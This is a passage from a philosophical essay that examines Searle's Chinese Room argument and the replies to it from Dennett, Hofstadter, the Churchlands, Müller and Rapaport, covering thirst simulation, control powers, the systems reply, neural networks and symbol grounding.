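A programmer could model this sequence on a PDP-10, a large computer that many AI laboratories used in the 1970s, and have it print a complaint that it was thirsty. Searle thinks nobody would have any reason to believe the complaint. He then imagines the same program running on a machine made of old beer cans, connected by levers and powered by windmills. The cans bang into one another where neurons would fire in the brain. At the end a can pops up with the complaint written on it, but Searle does not think the beer cans are thirsty either.

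The complaint itself is no evidence of a mental state, because a program with a single instruction could print it. Searle believes that "a residual behaviorism" in AI tempts people to infer human mental states from humanlike output. Any further lesson from the example must come from the model of the kidneys and the brain.

In the model, a number that stands for the level of angiotensin goes up, but there is no angiotensin in the computer. Renin and angiotensin are the usual causes of thirst, but it seems that thirst could exist without them. If a surgeon could stimulate the right neurons directly, the patient would presumably feel thirsty even if the kidneys played no part. The dispute is about whether something else could also replace the neurons, which are the last step in the causal chain. Searle's list of causes does not settle this, and he relies on the reader's confidence that computers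 and beer cans feel nothing.

There are other reasons to be confident that a PDP-10 is not thirsty. It does not need water, which would probably damage it. Its "thirst" does not make it look for water and does not end when it finds some. A functionalist who defines thirst by its causal role could therefore agree that the machine is not thirsty, and explain this by its organisation without mentioning what it is made of. Testing Searle's view against functionalism would require a machine that regulated its own water as an animal does, and it is much less obvious whether people would call that machine thirsty.

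Thirst is also an unusually bodily state, and the example may not carry over to more intellectual ones. A person working out 17 plus 25 on paper adds the 7 and the 5, writes down 2, carries 1 and adds up the tens to get 42. A program that simulates these steps also gets 42. Unlike simulated water, which can't quench anyone's thirst, this result is a real answer and is just as good for paying a bill.

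Searle would say that the machine calculates without thinking. He says his desk adding machine has "calculating capacities, but no intentionality". A person who works out a bill also knows that 42 is a number and that it is what he owes. This is a reasonable distinction between getting the answer to a sum and understanding it. The machine plainly gets the answer. The thirst example cannot show that the machine fails to understand it, because nobody has found anything that causes the understanding of a number in the way that angiotensin causes thirst.

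The beer cans do show how strong the thesis of strong AI is. If running the right program is enough for having a mind, and there is a right program for thirst, then beer cans running that program must be thirsty, and so must anything else that runs it. Someone who thinks the cans could be thirsty but doubts that they are has already given up strong AI.

### From "need not" to "cannot"

In *Minds, Brains and Science*, Searle set out another version of his case, which has four premises and four conclusions and relies on the difference between syntax and semantics. He told readers that its structure was so simple that they could see whether it was valid, and *Can a Machine Think?* (1997) examines whether it is. The argument about causes deserves the same test, and as it stands it is not valid.

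Premise 3 is about descriptions in general. A description of a dog need not be a dog, but a handwritten description of handwriting is itself an example of handwriting. Similarly, even if descriptions in general need not have the causes of what they describe, running the right program might be a special case in which the causes of thought are always present. The conclusion does not follow until someone rules out this possibility.

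Searle's point about moving a program to different hardware would exclude it, if some of that hardware always lacks the causes of thought. Premise 3 should therefore become: for every program, something could run it without having the causes of thought. If R stands for running a given program, C for having the causes of thought and T for thinking, the argument is then:

- R without C is possible.
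- T without C is impossible.
- Therefore R without T is possible.

This argument is valid, and if it holds for every program, then no program is sufficient for thinking. It no longer needs to mention descriptions. The fact that programs are formal is still a reason to believe that R without C is possible, since a formal program requires so little of the material that runs it. But the main evidence now comes from the beer cans, water pipes and other unlikely computers, and that evidence is only as strong as the judgement that they lack the causes of thought.

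Even the valid argument gives a limited conclusion, and people can easily take it for a stronger one:

| Claim | What it would take to establish it |
|---|---|
| No program is sufficient by itself for thinking | For each program, one possible system that runs it without thinking |
| Running a program never helps to produce thought | Evidence that programs play no part in the thinking of brains or other machines |
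| No electronic computer can think | Evidence that thought needs some physical property, and that electronic computers cannot have it |
| Nothing that runs a program thinks | Nothing could establish it if brains run programs, as Searle says they do |

Searle's "never" applies to the first of these claims. He means that running a program would not be enough, however good the program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states his narrow conclusion as the claim that programming a computer "could not produce real understanding". This is accurate if it means that programming alone could not do it, but a reader could also take it to mean that a programmed computer could never understand anything, which does not follow.

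Searle's conclusion that running a program is not sufficient by itself for thought does not rule out that running one might produce thought in suitable hardware. Striking a match is not sufficient by itself for a flame either, since there must also be oxygen, but it still helps cause the flame.

To show that a computer cannot have the causes of thought, and not just that it need not have them, Searle would have to identify the physical properties that produce thought and show that electronic computers lack them. He leaves that question to experiment, so his argument does not establish whether a particular computer thinks. If its premises are true, the argument is still enough to refute strong AI, because strong AI claims that running the right program must always produce thought.

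### Where the replies disagree

Some critics deny that a computer's symbols are only formal. Supporters of the robot reply, which Searle heard at Yale, would for example put the computer in a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols had causal connections with the things around it. Searle says this tacitly concedes that cognition is more than handling formal symbols. The concession may not trouble critics who believe the connections could give the symbols their content.

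Others deny that a running program is a description. They can agree that a printed program only describes a process, but say that running it makes a process happen.

The repaired version of premise 3 attracts the most opposition. It says that something could run any given program without having the causes of thought. Supporters of the systems reply deny that the Chinese room is an example, and supporters of the brain simulator reply deny that their machine is one. Functionalists have a general reason to agree with both, because they hold that the right causal organisation produces thought. Other critics doubt that Searle's strangest machines run the program at all. They think that a system must have a particular causal structure to count as running a program, and that some of his examples may lack it.

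Premise 4 has fewer opponents, because "equal powers" is such a weak requirement. Someone who thought that behaving intelligently simply is thinking could reject it, since the causes of the behaviour would then not matter. The other minds reply, also from Yale, suggests this view. Its supporters say that people know only from behaviour that others understand anything, so they should judge computers by the same test. Searle answers that he is asking what people attribute to others when they say that those others understand, not how they know it. Supporters of the many mansions reply can accept all the premises and the conclusion, since they no longer claim that a program is enough.

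## Whether a running program is only a description

The words "a program by itself" can refer to a written program or to a machine running one. Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, grants that a written program on a shelf causes nothing and cannot even add 2 and 2, let alone think. But proponents of strong AI ascribe minds only to machines that are running programs, and Dennett suspects that some of Searle's supporters find his conclusion obvious because they are picturing the program on the shelf.

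A machine that runs a program is a physical object, and loading the program changes it. According to Dennett, programming reorganises the object by changing which of its states follow which, and under what conditions. He assumes that Searle, at least, understands this. Searle thinks that reorganising a mindless object in this way could not by itself give it a mind, whereas Dennett thinks it could.

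The distinction between a program and a run of it weakens the argument that a program can at most describe a thought. The rulebook in the Chinese room describes a process. The man who follows the rulebook carries the process out, and each mark he makes helps determine the next. So a program may be only a description without its run being one, and Searle needs another reason to deny that the run is thinking.

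Dennett also questions whether programs are purely formal. He mentions lawsuits over whether people can patent a program or only copyright it, and says that a program is not purely formal if it includes details of the machine that runs it. This does little to weaken Searle's objection, because Searle can reply that by "program" he means the formal part.

### Effects of the program and effects of the hardware

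In a 1982 letter to The New York Review of Books, Dennett wrote that a running program can control an oil refinery, make out payroll cheques or guide nuclear missiles once someone connects the computer to the right equipment. He called these abilities control powers and insisted that they are real. The computer actually controls the refinery rather than simulating control of it.

Searle already had an answer, which was that any effect lost when the program moves to other hardware comes from the hardware.

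Suppose the refinery's program includes the rule "if the pressure passes the limit, open the relief valve". A computer connected to the valve by a cable opens it when the pressure passes the limit. If a clerk in another town applies the same rule to the same readings and writes "open the valve" on paper, the valve stays shut. Searle would be right to say that the program cannot open the valve without the cable. But if an engineer deletes the rule and leaves the cable in place, the valve also stays shut. The program therefore affects what the hardware does, although it needs suitable hardware to do so.

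Whether a key opens a lock depends on both its shape and its material. A brass key and a steel key of the same shape will open the same lock, while a wax key of that shape would bend. Similarly, if a program runs on some hardware without producing a certain effect, then the effect needs something besides the program, but the program may still contribute to it.

This is still a problem for strong AI if thought is like opening the valve, because the right program would then not be enough. Defenders of strong AI could add the connections to their claim. Searle's own later statement of strong AI, quoted by Dennett, does this by requiring "the right inputs and outputs". Defenders could also say that thought is more like working out that the valve should open, which both the clerk and the computer do.

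### Rainstorms and chess games

Searle points out that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet, but chess seems to be different. A program that simulates a chess player, choosing and announcing moves as the player would, is playing real chess, and its opponent can lose. A rainstorm needs water, but a chess game needs only legal moves in the right order, which people can make with ivory pieces, with marks on paper or by post.

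Hofstadter and Dennett, in their Reflection on Searle's paper in *The Mind's I*, discuss a similar case from computer science, in which programmers make one computer behave exactly like another of a different design. Programmers call this emulation, and keep the word "simulation" for models of other things, such as hurricanes and elections, which are almost always approximate. For example, a Sigma-5 could emulate a PDP-10 so well that its users would not know they weren't using a real one. The emulated PDP-10 is called a virtual machine, and it does the same computing as a real PDP-10 without having any of its circuits.

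Control is an intermediate case. The refinery program controls no oil while engineers test it on a refinery simulated on another computer, but the same program controls a real refinery once they connect it to the pipes. Whether a run counts as control therefore depends partly on what the program is connected to. Addition does not seem to depend on any such connection, although Searle later argued that even computation depends on an observer.

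These examples refute the principle that simulating something is never doing it. Searle could give up that principle and keep his objection if thought resembles rain and not chess. But he would then need a reason to group thought with rain, and there is none in the rainstorm example.

### Milk and arithmetic

Searle compared intentionality to milk, which no simulation of lactation would produce. Dennett (1980) made fun of this comparison in the title of his commentary, *The milk of human intentionality*, which was printed with Searle's paper. He did not believe that Searle could really think of intentionality as a marvellous fluid. He suspected that Searle's concern with what is inside a control system was a misconceived attempt to capture the point of view of a conscious agent.

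The argument depends largely on what thinking is compared to. If brains produce thoughts in the way cows produce milk, a machine that copied the process without the chemistry would produce nothing. Working out a sum is different, because carrying out the steps gives the answer without having to produce any substance.

Searle wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that the brain's processes cause mental states, and that these states are also features of the brain at a higher level of description, not an "extra juice". He compared them with the liquidity of water, which results from the behaviour of the molecules and is a feature of the water itself.

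Liquidity is a better comparison than milk, since it can't be separated from the water. A computer simulation of water is not liquid, so the comparison still illustrates Searle's point about simulation. But water, oil and mercury are all liquid because their molecules or atoms, though different, can move past one another while staying close together. Liquidity seems to depend more on how a thing's parts interact than on what they are, and functionalists say something similar about thought.

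Searle replies, as he does about his adding machine, that a pocket calculator that shows "9" does not know that "9" means 9. Even if simulated addition is addition, it does not follow that simulated understanding is understanding.

The rejoinder does not show what the calculator lacks. A person who knows what "9" means can also put nine plates on a table, notice when one is missing and object to a bill for ten. If understanding "9" consists in such abilities, it is more like playing chess, which a computer can really do, than like making milk, which it can only simulate, and the calculator just does too little. Searle thinks that a machine could do all these things and still not understand. The calculator cannot test his view, because it lacks these abilities as well as whatever else he thinks understanding requires.

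### The systems reply

If understanding is something done, we can also ask what does it. Searle looked for understanding in the man in the Chinese room. Supporters of the systems reply, which he heard at Berkeley, say that the whole system understands the stories and that the man is only one part of it. The system also includes the ledger of rules, the scratch paper, the pencils and the stock of Chinese symbols.

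Searle answers by putting the whole system inside the man. The man memorises the ledger and the symbols and does all the calculations in his head, so he can leave the room and work outdoors. He still understands no Chinese. Searle infers that the system does not understand Chinese either, because everything in the system is in the man.

This inference is doubtful, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks. A man's brain may weigh 1.4 kilograms, for example, while the man weighs far more. In a closer example, a faulty program may crash the virtual PDP-10 while the Sigma-5 it runs on keeps working as usual. The man who has memorised the rules might run the Chinese system in the same way that the Sigma-5 runs the virtual PDP-10. Normally, if anything in a person understands Chinese, the person does too, but people don't normally memorise a program large enough to pass for a second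 speaker.

Searle considers a version of this suggestion in which the man contains one subsystem that understands English and another that understands Chinese. He replies that the two are not even remotely alike, because the English subsystem knows that the stories are about restaurants and hamburgers, whereas the Chinese subsystem knows only which squiggle follows which. But it is the man who knows the rules about squiggles, and he knows them in English. The dispute is over whether the Chinese subsystem knows anything about hamburgers, and Searle seems to settle it by again describing what the man knows.

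Searle's demand for a reason to believe in the Chinese subsystem is more effective. As far as he can tell, the only reason is that the man has a program and gives the right answers, and he meant the Chinese Room to show that this is not enough. He says the same reason would commit people to the view that his stomach understands, since someone could describe digestion as information processing too. The AI researcher John McCarthy, whom Searle quotes, had in fact written in 1979 that machines as simple as thermostats "can be said to have beliefs". Hofstadter and Dennett answer that no fixed way of interpreting a liver or a car engine would reveal a system that represents the world and keeps its representations up to date.

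Hofstadter and Dennett also complain about how much Searle asks his readers to imagine. Working through an AI program of the time by hand would have taken days, if not weeks or months. A program that could pass the Turing test would be far larger, and they guess that the man would have to memorise millions or even billions of pages. They joke that he might produce one answer a century. In their view, almost all the understanding would lie in the symbols on the pages and almost none in the man.

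The size of the task makes Searle's example less persuasive, because nobody has experience of a system with a billion pages of rules. But it does not refute him, since he can stipulate a man with a superhuman memory, as he did in 1982.

### Bits of paper

In the 1980 paper, Searle mocked the idea that a man who understands no Chinese might understand it in conjunction with "bits of paper". Hofstadter and Dennett misquoted this as "a few slips of paper", repeated the mistake several times, and argued that the phrase showed Searle had overlooked the system's size. Searle accused them of fabricating the quotation. In The New York Review of Books of 24 June 1982, Dennett apologised for the error but denied that their case depended on the misquotation. He suggested that readers imagine the man together with the Library of Congress and its staff, which sounds more like a system with powers that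 none of its parts has.

The letter also quotes Searle as telling Dennett that all the paper in the world adds nothing to the neurophysiological powers of the man's brain. Dennett replied that nobody had claimed it did. Those who defend the systems reply say that the whole system understands, not that it gives the man any new power.

Dennett had also said in his 1980 commentary that he understands English and his brain doesn't. Searle found this as implausible as saying that a man digests pizza but his stomach and digestive tract do not. Dennett answered that the example depends on the verb. A stomach digests pizza but does not enjoy it, and it is pointless to look for the part of a person that does. He thought people make the same mistake in reverse when they deny that a system understands Chinese because none of its parts does.

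"Understand" does seem closer to "enjoy" than to "digest", so Dennett has the better argument here. But it does not follow that the Chinese room understands anything. The whole room may lack understanding just as its parts do, in the same way that neither a car nor any of its parts enjoys pizza.

Searle replied that he had never denied that a system can have properties its parts lack. He called the distinction between levels valid but irrelevant, because neither the man nor the system has any way of attaching meanings to the Chinese symbols. This changes his argument, because readers can imagine being the man and find that they would understand no Chinese, but they cannot check the system in the same way. For the system, Searle has to rely on the general claim that syntax is not sufficient for semantics, which the Chinese Room was supposed to support.

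Neither Dennett nor Searle establishes as much as he wanted in their 1982 exchange. Dennett is right that the man's ignorance does not prove that nothing in the room understands Chinese, but the difference between a system and its parts is no reason to think that something in the room does understand it, as Searle says.

### The demon in the woman's brain

The philosopher John Haugeland described a case in which Searle himself attributed understanding to the whole system. As Hofstadter and Dennett retell it, a woman's neurons can no longer send chemical signals. A tiny, extremely fast demon lives in her brain, and whenever a neuron would have sent a signal, he tickles the next neuron so that it responds as usual. The woman talks and acts as she would if she were healthy.

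Hofstadter and Dennett treat Searle's and Haugeland's examples as settings of the same five knobs:

| What the knob changes | Searle's Chinese room | Haugeland's example |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Paper and symbols | Neurons and chemicals |
| Level of detail | Concepts and ideas | Neuron firings |
| Size | A room | A brain |
| Who carries out the steps | A man | A tiny demon |
| Speed | One step every few seconds | Fast enough to keep up with the brain |

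Searle answered that the woman still thinks, because her neurons still have the right causal powers and "just need some help from the demon". Hofstadter and Dennett say that he has adopted the systems reply, since he listens to the woman and ignores the demon, who carries out the steps. They then suppose that her brain is the size of the Earth and the demon is the size of a man and works at a man's pace. They think that if the systems reply was compelling for the small brain, it should still be compelling for the large one.

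Searle's position is consistent, because he thinks the woman has the right causal powers and the Chinese room does not. But his answer allows that a system can understand something that whoever carries out its steps does not. So the man's ignorance of Chinese is not enough to show that the room doesn't understand it. Searle must also claim that paper and pencils lack the causal powers of neurons, which makes the Chinese Room argument rely on the shadow claim.

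In a more recent blog post, *Searle's Inside Man*, Zinbiel gives a reason for distrusting the man's verdict. He imagines a room with one slot for Chinese and another for English. After a conversation in Chinese about burgers, someone posts the same question through both slots, asking whether the room knows what they have been discussing. The man answers the English question himself, without consulting the program, and says that he does not. The program's answer to the Chinese question is "of course". Zinbiel compares the man to someone who reviews a film after watching it one pixel at a time.

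This explains how the man could be wrong about the system, but the system's answer in Chinese is no better evidence of understanding than the beer cans' message is of thirst. Whether the system understands depends on what else it can do.

### Control powers and speed

Hofstadter and Dennett argue that a machine's design and programs would give it the causal powers it needs to think. Dennett identifies these with control powers. He argues that anything with all the relevant causal powers of food, such as keeping people alive, helping them grow and tasting good, is food. By the same reasoning, an artificial brain that could control a body in all its activities would give that body a mind.

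In *Fast Thinking*, Dennett argues that speed is part of what control requires. He even thinks it may be impossible to program an electronic computer to control a body as quickly and intelligently as a human brain does. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An animal that cannot work out what is happening around it in time cannot fend for itself, however complex its brain is.
2. A computer that does only one thing at a time would be too slow for some of this work, even if its signals travelled at the speed of light. Controlling a human body therefore requires many processes in parallel.
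3. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski estimated that the brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, about 100,000 times as many as the parallel computers of the day.
4. If neurons also use the molecules inside them to process information, the brain may do far more than that, and electronic chips may be unable to keep up.

Dennett calls the last step highly speculative. He reports that another neuroscientist, Rodolfo Llinás, told him that neurons could not use the speed of their molecules because the molecules' effects spread too slowly. Supercomputers passed 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second in 2008, though a computer operation may not be equivalent to what Sejnowski was counting. Dennett was ready to bet that anything as clever as C3PO, the robot in *Star Wars*, would turn out to have an organic brain controlling it. The bet was about which materials are fast enough, so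 he could lose it without giving up his theory.

Dennett agrees with Searle that the brain's biochemistry may be essential to human thought, but his reason is speed. He compares two machines that run the same program, one of which is made of beer cans and string and runs a million times slower. If the fast machine takes one second to react, the slow one takes more than eleven days. Both compute the same function, but only the fast one could guide a body through the world. Dennett says people may therefore call the fast machine a mind but not the slow one.

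Dennett holds that strong AI is committed only to the weaker claim that a computer with the right program has a mind if it is fast enough to operate a body. The speed condition gives him an answer to Searle, who complained in 1982 that on Dennett's view any hunk of junk with the right program, inputs and outputs must have mental states. But it also implies that running the right program is not enough by itself, so strong AI as Searle defined it is false.

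Speed also may not affect whether something thinks. A person whose brain ran a thousand times slower could not cross a road safely, but he might still think, very slowly. Dennett admits that only relative speed matters, so the beer cans would do just as well if the world around them slowed down to match. They could then gain a mind without changing at all. That is acceptable if a mind is whatever controls a body well enough, but very strange if having a mind means having an inner life.

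### A power that makes no difference to behaviour

Searle allows that a machine could have all the brain's control powers. In The New York Review of Books, he says that a robot connected to a system of beer cans could in principle behave exactly like a human being and might still have no mental states. He compares this to a steam locomotive and an electric one, which can pull the same train at the same speed by different means.

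The locomotives show that two things can perform equally well while working differently inside. But anyone who opens them up will find a boiler in one and a motor in the other, and engineers know what each contributes. Searle has not named a comparable property that brains have and the robot lacks.

Dennett argues that if this further power is physical, it must have physical effects that outsiders can detect, at least in principle. He asks where these effects would appear if not in behaviour, and is tempted to conclude that Searle is some sort of dualist. That conclusion would be too quick, because the power could be physical in the same way as a brain's heat, which instruments can detect even if it makes no difference to what the person says. Instruments might detect a property that neurons have and chips lack, but they could not show that this property is what produces thought.

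People can report when they are conscious, but studying them would not settle whether thought needs a particular chemical process. Even if some process stopped whenever an anaesthetic made patients unconscious and started again when they woke, it might matter only because control of behaviour depends on it, since patients under an anaesthetic also stop talking and moving. Searle would need a case in which thought disappears while all the powers of control remain, and nobody could recognise such a case from the outside.

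Searle can reply that each person knows from his own case that he thinks. Dennett points out that this would settle little, because if surgeons opened a man's head and found silicon chips, only he would know that chips can produce intentionality. Dennett also asks how Searle knows that all human brains produce it. Perhaps the brains of left-handed people only control their bodies. Asking them would not help, because they would say they understand either way.

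Searle can reasonably answer that left-handed people's brains are so similar to everyone else's that it would be very surprising if they lacked such an important power. That answer does not extend to silicon chips, which differ from brains in many ways, and nobody knows which of the differences matter. The same problem arose when Searle imagined doctors replacing a patient's failing brain with chips, so that the patient's voice kept reporting sights he could no longer see. Dennett (1993), in *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind*, objected that neither the doctors nor the patient could tell whether the chips had produced a new consciousness of their own.

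In *Fast Thinking*, Dennett concludes that Searle's real subject is consciousness and that his argument about syntax and semantics is a distraction. He says Searle never considers whether a system could understand something unconsciously. This seems right about the Chinese Room, which persuades people because they can imagine how it would feel to be the man in the room. In a later letter to The New York Review of Books, Dennett says that Searle has tradition on his side and admits that his own view is remarkably counterintuitive at first. He expects consciousness to remain a mystery until someone shows that one of our most obvious intuitions about it is false.

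Searle complained in The New York Review of Books that Dennett could not explain how a program gets from syntax to meaning, because Dennett does not believe that anything literally has mental states with meanings of their own. Dennett more or less accepts this description. He says running the right program on a fast enough machine is sufficient for derived intentionality, the kind that the words "it is raining" have because people use them to talk about the weather. He also says there is no other kind, so even a person's belief that it is raining is not about the rain in the intrinsic way Searle supposes.

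## Whether formal symbols can have contents of their own

Dennett holds that all meaning is derived. Many other critics agree with Searle that a person's thoughts have contents of their own, but they think a machine's symbols could too. Searle argues that this is impossible for any symbols that a machine handles only by their form. He set out his reasons as a short list of premises in *Minds, Brains and Science* (1984) and restated them in Scientific American in 1990.

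### Searle's axioms

Searle, in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, calls the premises axioms. Three of them make up his case against strong AI:

1. Computer programs are formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself is not the same as semantics and is not sufficient for it.

Searle concludes that a program by itself is neither a mind nor sufficient for one. Suppose that running some program were sufficient for having a mind. Minds have contents, so running the program would also be sufficient for having contents. But a program supplies only syntax, so syntax would be sufficient for semantics, which contradicts axiom 3.

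This derivation works only if axiom 1 means that programs are purely formal. A sonnet is formal in that it has fourteen lines and a rhyme scheme, but it can also be about love. Searle intends the stronger meaning. He says that the 0s and 1s in a program have no essential physical properties and that a programmer or user can let them stand for anything.

Searle adds a fourth axiom, that brains cause minds, and uses it to reach the same conclusions about brains and artificial minds as in the abstract of his 1980 paper. If axiom 3 is false, the only part of these conclusions that still follows is that an artificial mind would need causal powers equal to the brain's.

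Searle says that the Chinese Room demonstrated axiom 3, but also that the axiom is, at one level, true by definition. If it were true by definition, the thought experiment would be unnecessary. The definitions show only that having a certain shape is different from having a meaning, but different properties can still be inseparable. For example, having three equal sides is different from having three equal angles, but every triangle with equal sides has equal angles.

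### The luminous room

In *Could a Machine Think?*, published in the same issue of the magazine, the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland reply that axiom 3 may be true but that Searle cannot claim to know it. Classical AI, the attempt to produce intelligence by writing rules for symbols, assumes that syntactic elements with the right organisation, inputs and outputs can produce the mental states that people have. Someone who starts from axiom 3 has assumed that this is false. The Churchlands reckon that the axiom already supplies 90 percent of Searle's conclusion.

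They illustrate the mistake with a parallel argument. In 1864 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The Churchlands imagine an opponent who answers him as Searle answers strong AI:

| | Searle | Maxwell's imaginary opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Axiom 1 | Programs are formal | Electricity and magnetism are forces |
| Axiom 2 | Minds have contents | The essential property of light is luminance |
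| Axiom 3 | Syntax is not sufficient for semantics | Forces are not sufficient for luminance |
| Conclusion | Programs are not sufficient for minds | Electricity and magnetism are not sufficient for light |
| Thought experiment | A man handles Chinese symbols and understands nothing | A man waves a magnet in a dark room and sees nothing |

According to Maxwell's theory, a man who waves a magnet up and down produces electromagnetic waves. An opponent points out that the room stays pitch-black and concludes that light cannot be electromagnetic. He is wrong, because the room contains radiation of the same kind as light. The man moves the magnet about 10<sup>15</sup> times too slowly, so the waves are far too long and weak for human eyes to detect.

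The Churchlands give real examples of this sort of mistake. Bishop Berkeley could not see how waves in the air could be sound, and Blake and Goethe found it inconceivable that small particles could be light. Imagination is often a poor guide to what is true, especially on subjects people know little about, and in 1990 nobody knew much about how meaning arises.

The example shows that the man's failure to find any understanding is weak support for axiom 3. It does not show that the axiom is false. Physicists accepted Maxwell's theory because electromagnetic waves turned out to behave like light in one respect after another, and defenders of strong AI would need similar evidence about symbols and meaning. The example also does not show that the Chinese room understands Chinese, and the Churchlands agree with Searle that it doesn't.

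Searle answered that the two cases are not alike. Light is explained by physical causes, and physicists could discover more about them. On his view, formal symbols can only bring about the next step of the program, so there is nothing more to discover about 0s and 1s. He thinks it is logically possible for a computer's hardware to give off consciousness as well as heat, but scientifically out of the question. Even if it happened, it would not help strong AI, which says that the hardware doesn't matter.

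Searle's reply is a good answer to anyone who expects symbols to produce meaning as a lamp produces light. It is less effective against the Churchlands, who used the luminous room analogy mainly to show that intuitions about a strange room are unreliable. Searle also considers only abstract syntax and the physics of a particular machine, leaving out the causal organisation that functionalists appeal to.

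### Brain-like networks and the Chinese gym

The Churchlands also doubted that classical AI would succeed, but they based their doubt on its results. By the late 1970s, programs for tasks such as recognising objects needed far more time than an animal's visual system, although signals in a computer travel about a million times faster than signals in a brain. The Churchlands attributed the brain's advantage to its organisation. The eye, for example, sends almost a million signals to the brain at once instead of a few at a time.

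They therefore recommended artificial neural networks. A simple one has three layers of units that work a little like neurons:

1. An input, such as a picture, sets each unit in the bottom layer to some level of activity.
2. Each of these units sends a signal to every unit in the middle layer, through connections of different strengths.
3. Each middle unit adds up what it receives and sends its own signals to the top layer.
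4. The pattern of activity in the top layer is the output.

Researchers can train a neural network to recognise a hamburger without writing rules for it. They give the network many examples of inputs with the right outputs and adjust the strengths of its connections until it gives the right outputs itself. What it has learned is spread over all the connections. The Churchlands say that such a network does not basically work by applying rules to symbols, and that Searle's argument would therefore not apply to it even if the argument were sound.

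Searle disagreed, and replaced the Chinese room with a Chinese gym, a hall full of men who speak only English. The men do the work of the units and connections in a network that answers questions in Chinese. None of them understands Chinese, and Searle says the system as a whole has no way to learn what any Chinese word means.

The Churchlands reply that no neuron understands English either, although a whole brain can. They also object that Searle's gym is too small. A human brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, each with over 1,000 connections, so Searle would need at least 10<sup>14</sup> people to have one for every connection, which is the population of more than 10,000 Earths. If someone did assemble them and copied every pathway faithfully, the Churchlands think it would be natural to assume that this slow and peculiar brain could think.

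Searle allows that the gym might have mental features that come from its size and complexity, but he says they would have nothing to do with computation. One man working step by step can do any computation that many men can do together. So if the one man does not understand Chinese just by doing the computation, the many men don't either.

Searle seems to be right that networks are no exception. In 1990 researchers usually ran them as programs on ordinary computers, and a man with a pencil could do the same arithmetic. But this only extends the original argument, with its weaknesses, to networks. Searle still has to show that nothing besides the man understands.

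Searle's objection need not apply to a network built as a physical device. The Churchlands describe an artificial retina and an artificial cochlea (the part of the inner ear that responds to sound) that Carver Mead built on chips at the California Institute of Technology. The chips contain no brain chemicals, but they respond to real light and sound, and their output closely resembles that of the animal organs. The Churchlands do not claim that the retina sees anything, since it is not connected to the rest of a visual system. Searle could accept that even a whole brain made of such chips thinks, provided that its physical powers and not its program produced the thinking.

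### One set of symbols, several readings

Searle has another argument for axiom 3, which depends less on what the man notices. Suppose that undetected Chinese thinking is going on in the room. Searle asks what would make it Chinese thinking. The programmers knew Chinese and meant the symbols as Chinese, but the man gets bored and takes them as moves in a chess game, and a woman looking through the window takes them as predictions about the stock market. Searle sees no reason to prefer one of these meanings to the others, and infers that the symbols have none of their own.

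Finding another reading that works is harder than Searle suggests. The man can decide that a symbol stands for a bishop's move, but after a few pages of conversation the resulting game would probably be full of illegal moves. Similarly, a long message in a simple code usually has only one sensible solution, because wrong solutions soon produce nonsense.

Some patterns, however, have two good readings. Müller (2009), in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, gives the example of an XOR gate, a switching circuit that outputs a 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is a 1. An engineer can read this as logic ("one or the other but not both") or as adding two binary digits without carrying. The circuit does the same thing on both readings, and nothing inside it shows which is correct.

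If only one reading of the Chinese symbols made sense, a clever outsider could work out what they mean, but this would not show that they mean anything to the machine. A defender of strong AI has to explain how a symbol's meaning could depend on the machine and its surroundings, regardless of how an observer interprets it.

### The language of thought

The philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed a way for a machine to handle meaningful symbols without responding to their meanings. On his view, people think in a language of thought, which consists of symbols in the brain that combine as words do in sentences. Müller quotes Fodor's claim that mental processes are causally sensitive only to the syntax of these symbols, not their meaning. Fodor thus accepts that mental processes respond only to form, as Searle says computers do, but he also holds that the symbols have meanings. His theory has to explain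 how such processes could produce sensible trains of thought.

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, gives an example from logic in *Semantics as Syntax*, published in the American Philosophical Association's *Philosophy and Computers* (2017). He presents a set of marks and rules without saying what they are for. Under one rule, in simpler notation, anyone who has F3(A, B) and A may write B. A reader can follow it by matching letters, like the rule about rain and the wet street.

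Now let A stand for "the hamburger is burned" and B for "the man is angry", and let F3(A, B) mean "if A, then B":

| What the machine has or does | What it means |
|---|---|
| It has stored F3(A, B) | If the hamburger is burned, the man is angry |
| It has stored A | The hamburger is burned |
| It matches the stored A with the A inside F3(A, B) and writes B | The man is angry |

This inference, which logicians call modus ponens, is valid, meaning that whenever the two stored sentences are true, the new one must be true as well. The machine does not need to know this, because the rule's author has made sure that matching the shapes never leads from truths to a falsehood. Searle's axiom 3 does not conflict with this result, because the result is about symbols that already have meanings.

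But the rule works just as well if A means "the cat is hungry" and B means "the cat is noisy". Nor does the rule determine that F3 means "if". It would still be valid if F3(A, B) meant "A and B", since B follows from "A and B". Another of Rapaport's rules excludes this reading by allowing anyone who can derive B from A to write F3(A, B). Since A follows from itself, under that reading a machine could write "A and A" even when A is false. With enough rules, then, logic can narrow down the meanings of words like "if" and "and", but it can't connect A with hamburgers.

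Müller also concludes that a language of thought cannot begin to work until it contains meaningful symbols, so a child cannot get the first ones by thinking in that language. Either the child is born with them or something other than computation supplies them. Fodor was willing to accept that some meaning is innate. He also asked how a process that merely turns one symbol into another could guarantee the links with the world on which meaning depends. The next three proposals concern where the meaning of a symbol such as "hamburger" might come from.

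### Causal links to hamburgers

The robot reply gives the machine a television camera and limbs. Suppose the robot's computer produces a certain symbol whenever a hamburger is in front of the camera, and this symbol helps make the arm reach for the plate. A supporter of the reply can say that the symbol means "hamburger" because hamburgers cause it. The programmers may call it G0051 or anything else, since its meaning no longer depends on them.

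Searle answers by imagining himself inside the robot in place of the computer. He receives Chinese symbols and hands back others, not knowing that some of the symbols he receives come from the camera and some he returns drive the motors. When a hamburger appears, he receives one squiggle and returns another, and the arm moves, but he has no idea that a hamburger is involved. Searle concludes that the robot has no intentional states and moves only because of its wiring and its program.

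Searle's answer has the same weakness as his answer to the systems reply. A cell in a person's optic nerve passes on signals from the eye and knows nothing about hamburgers, but the person can still see one. If the symbol's content comes from its link with hamburgers, whoever carries the symbol doesn't need to know about the link.

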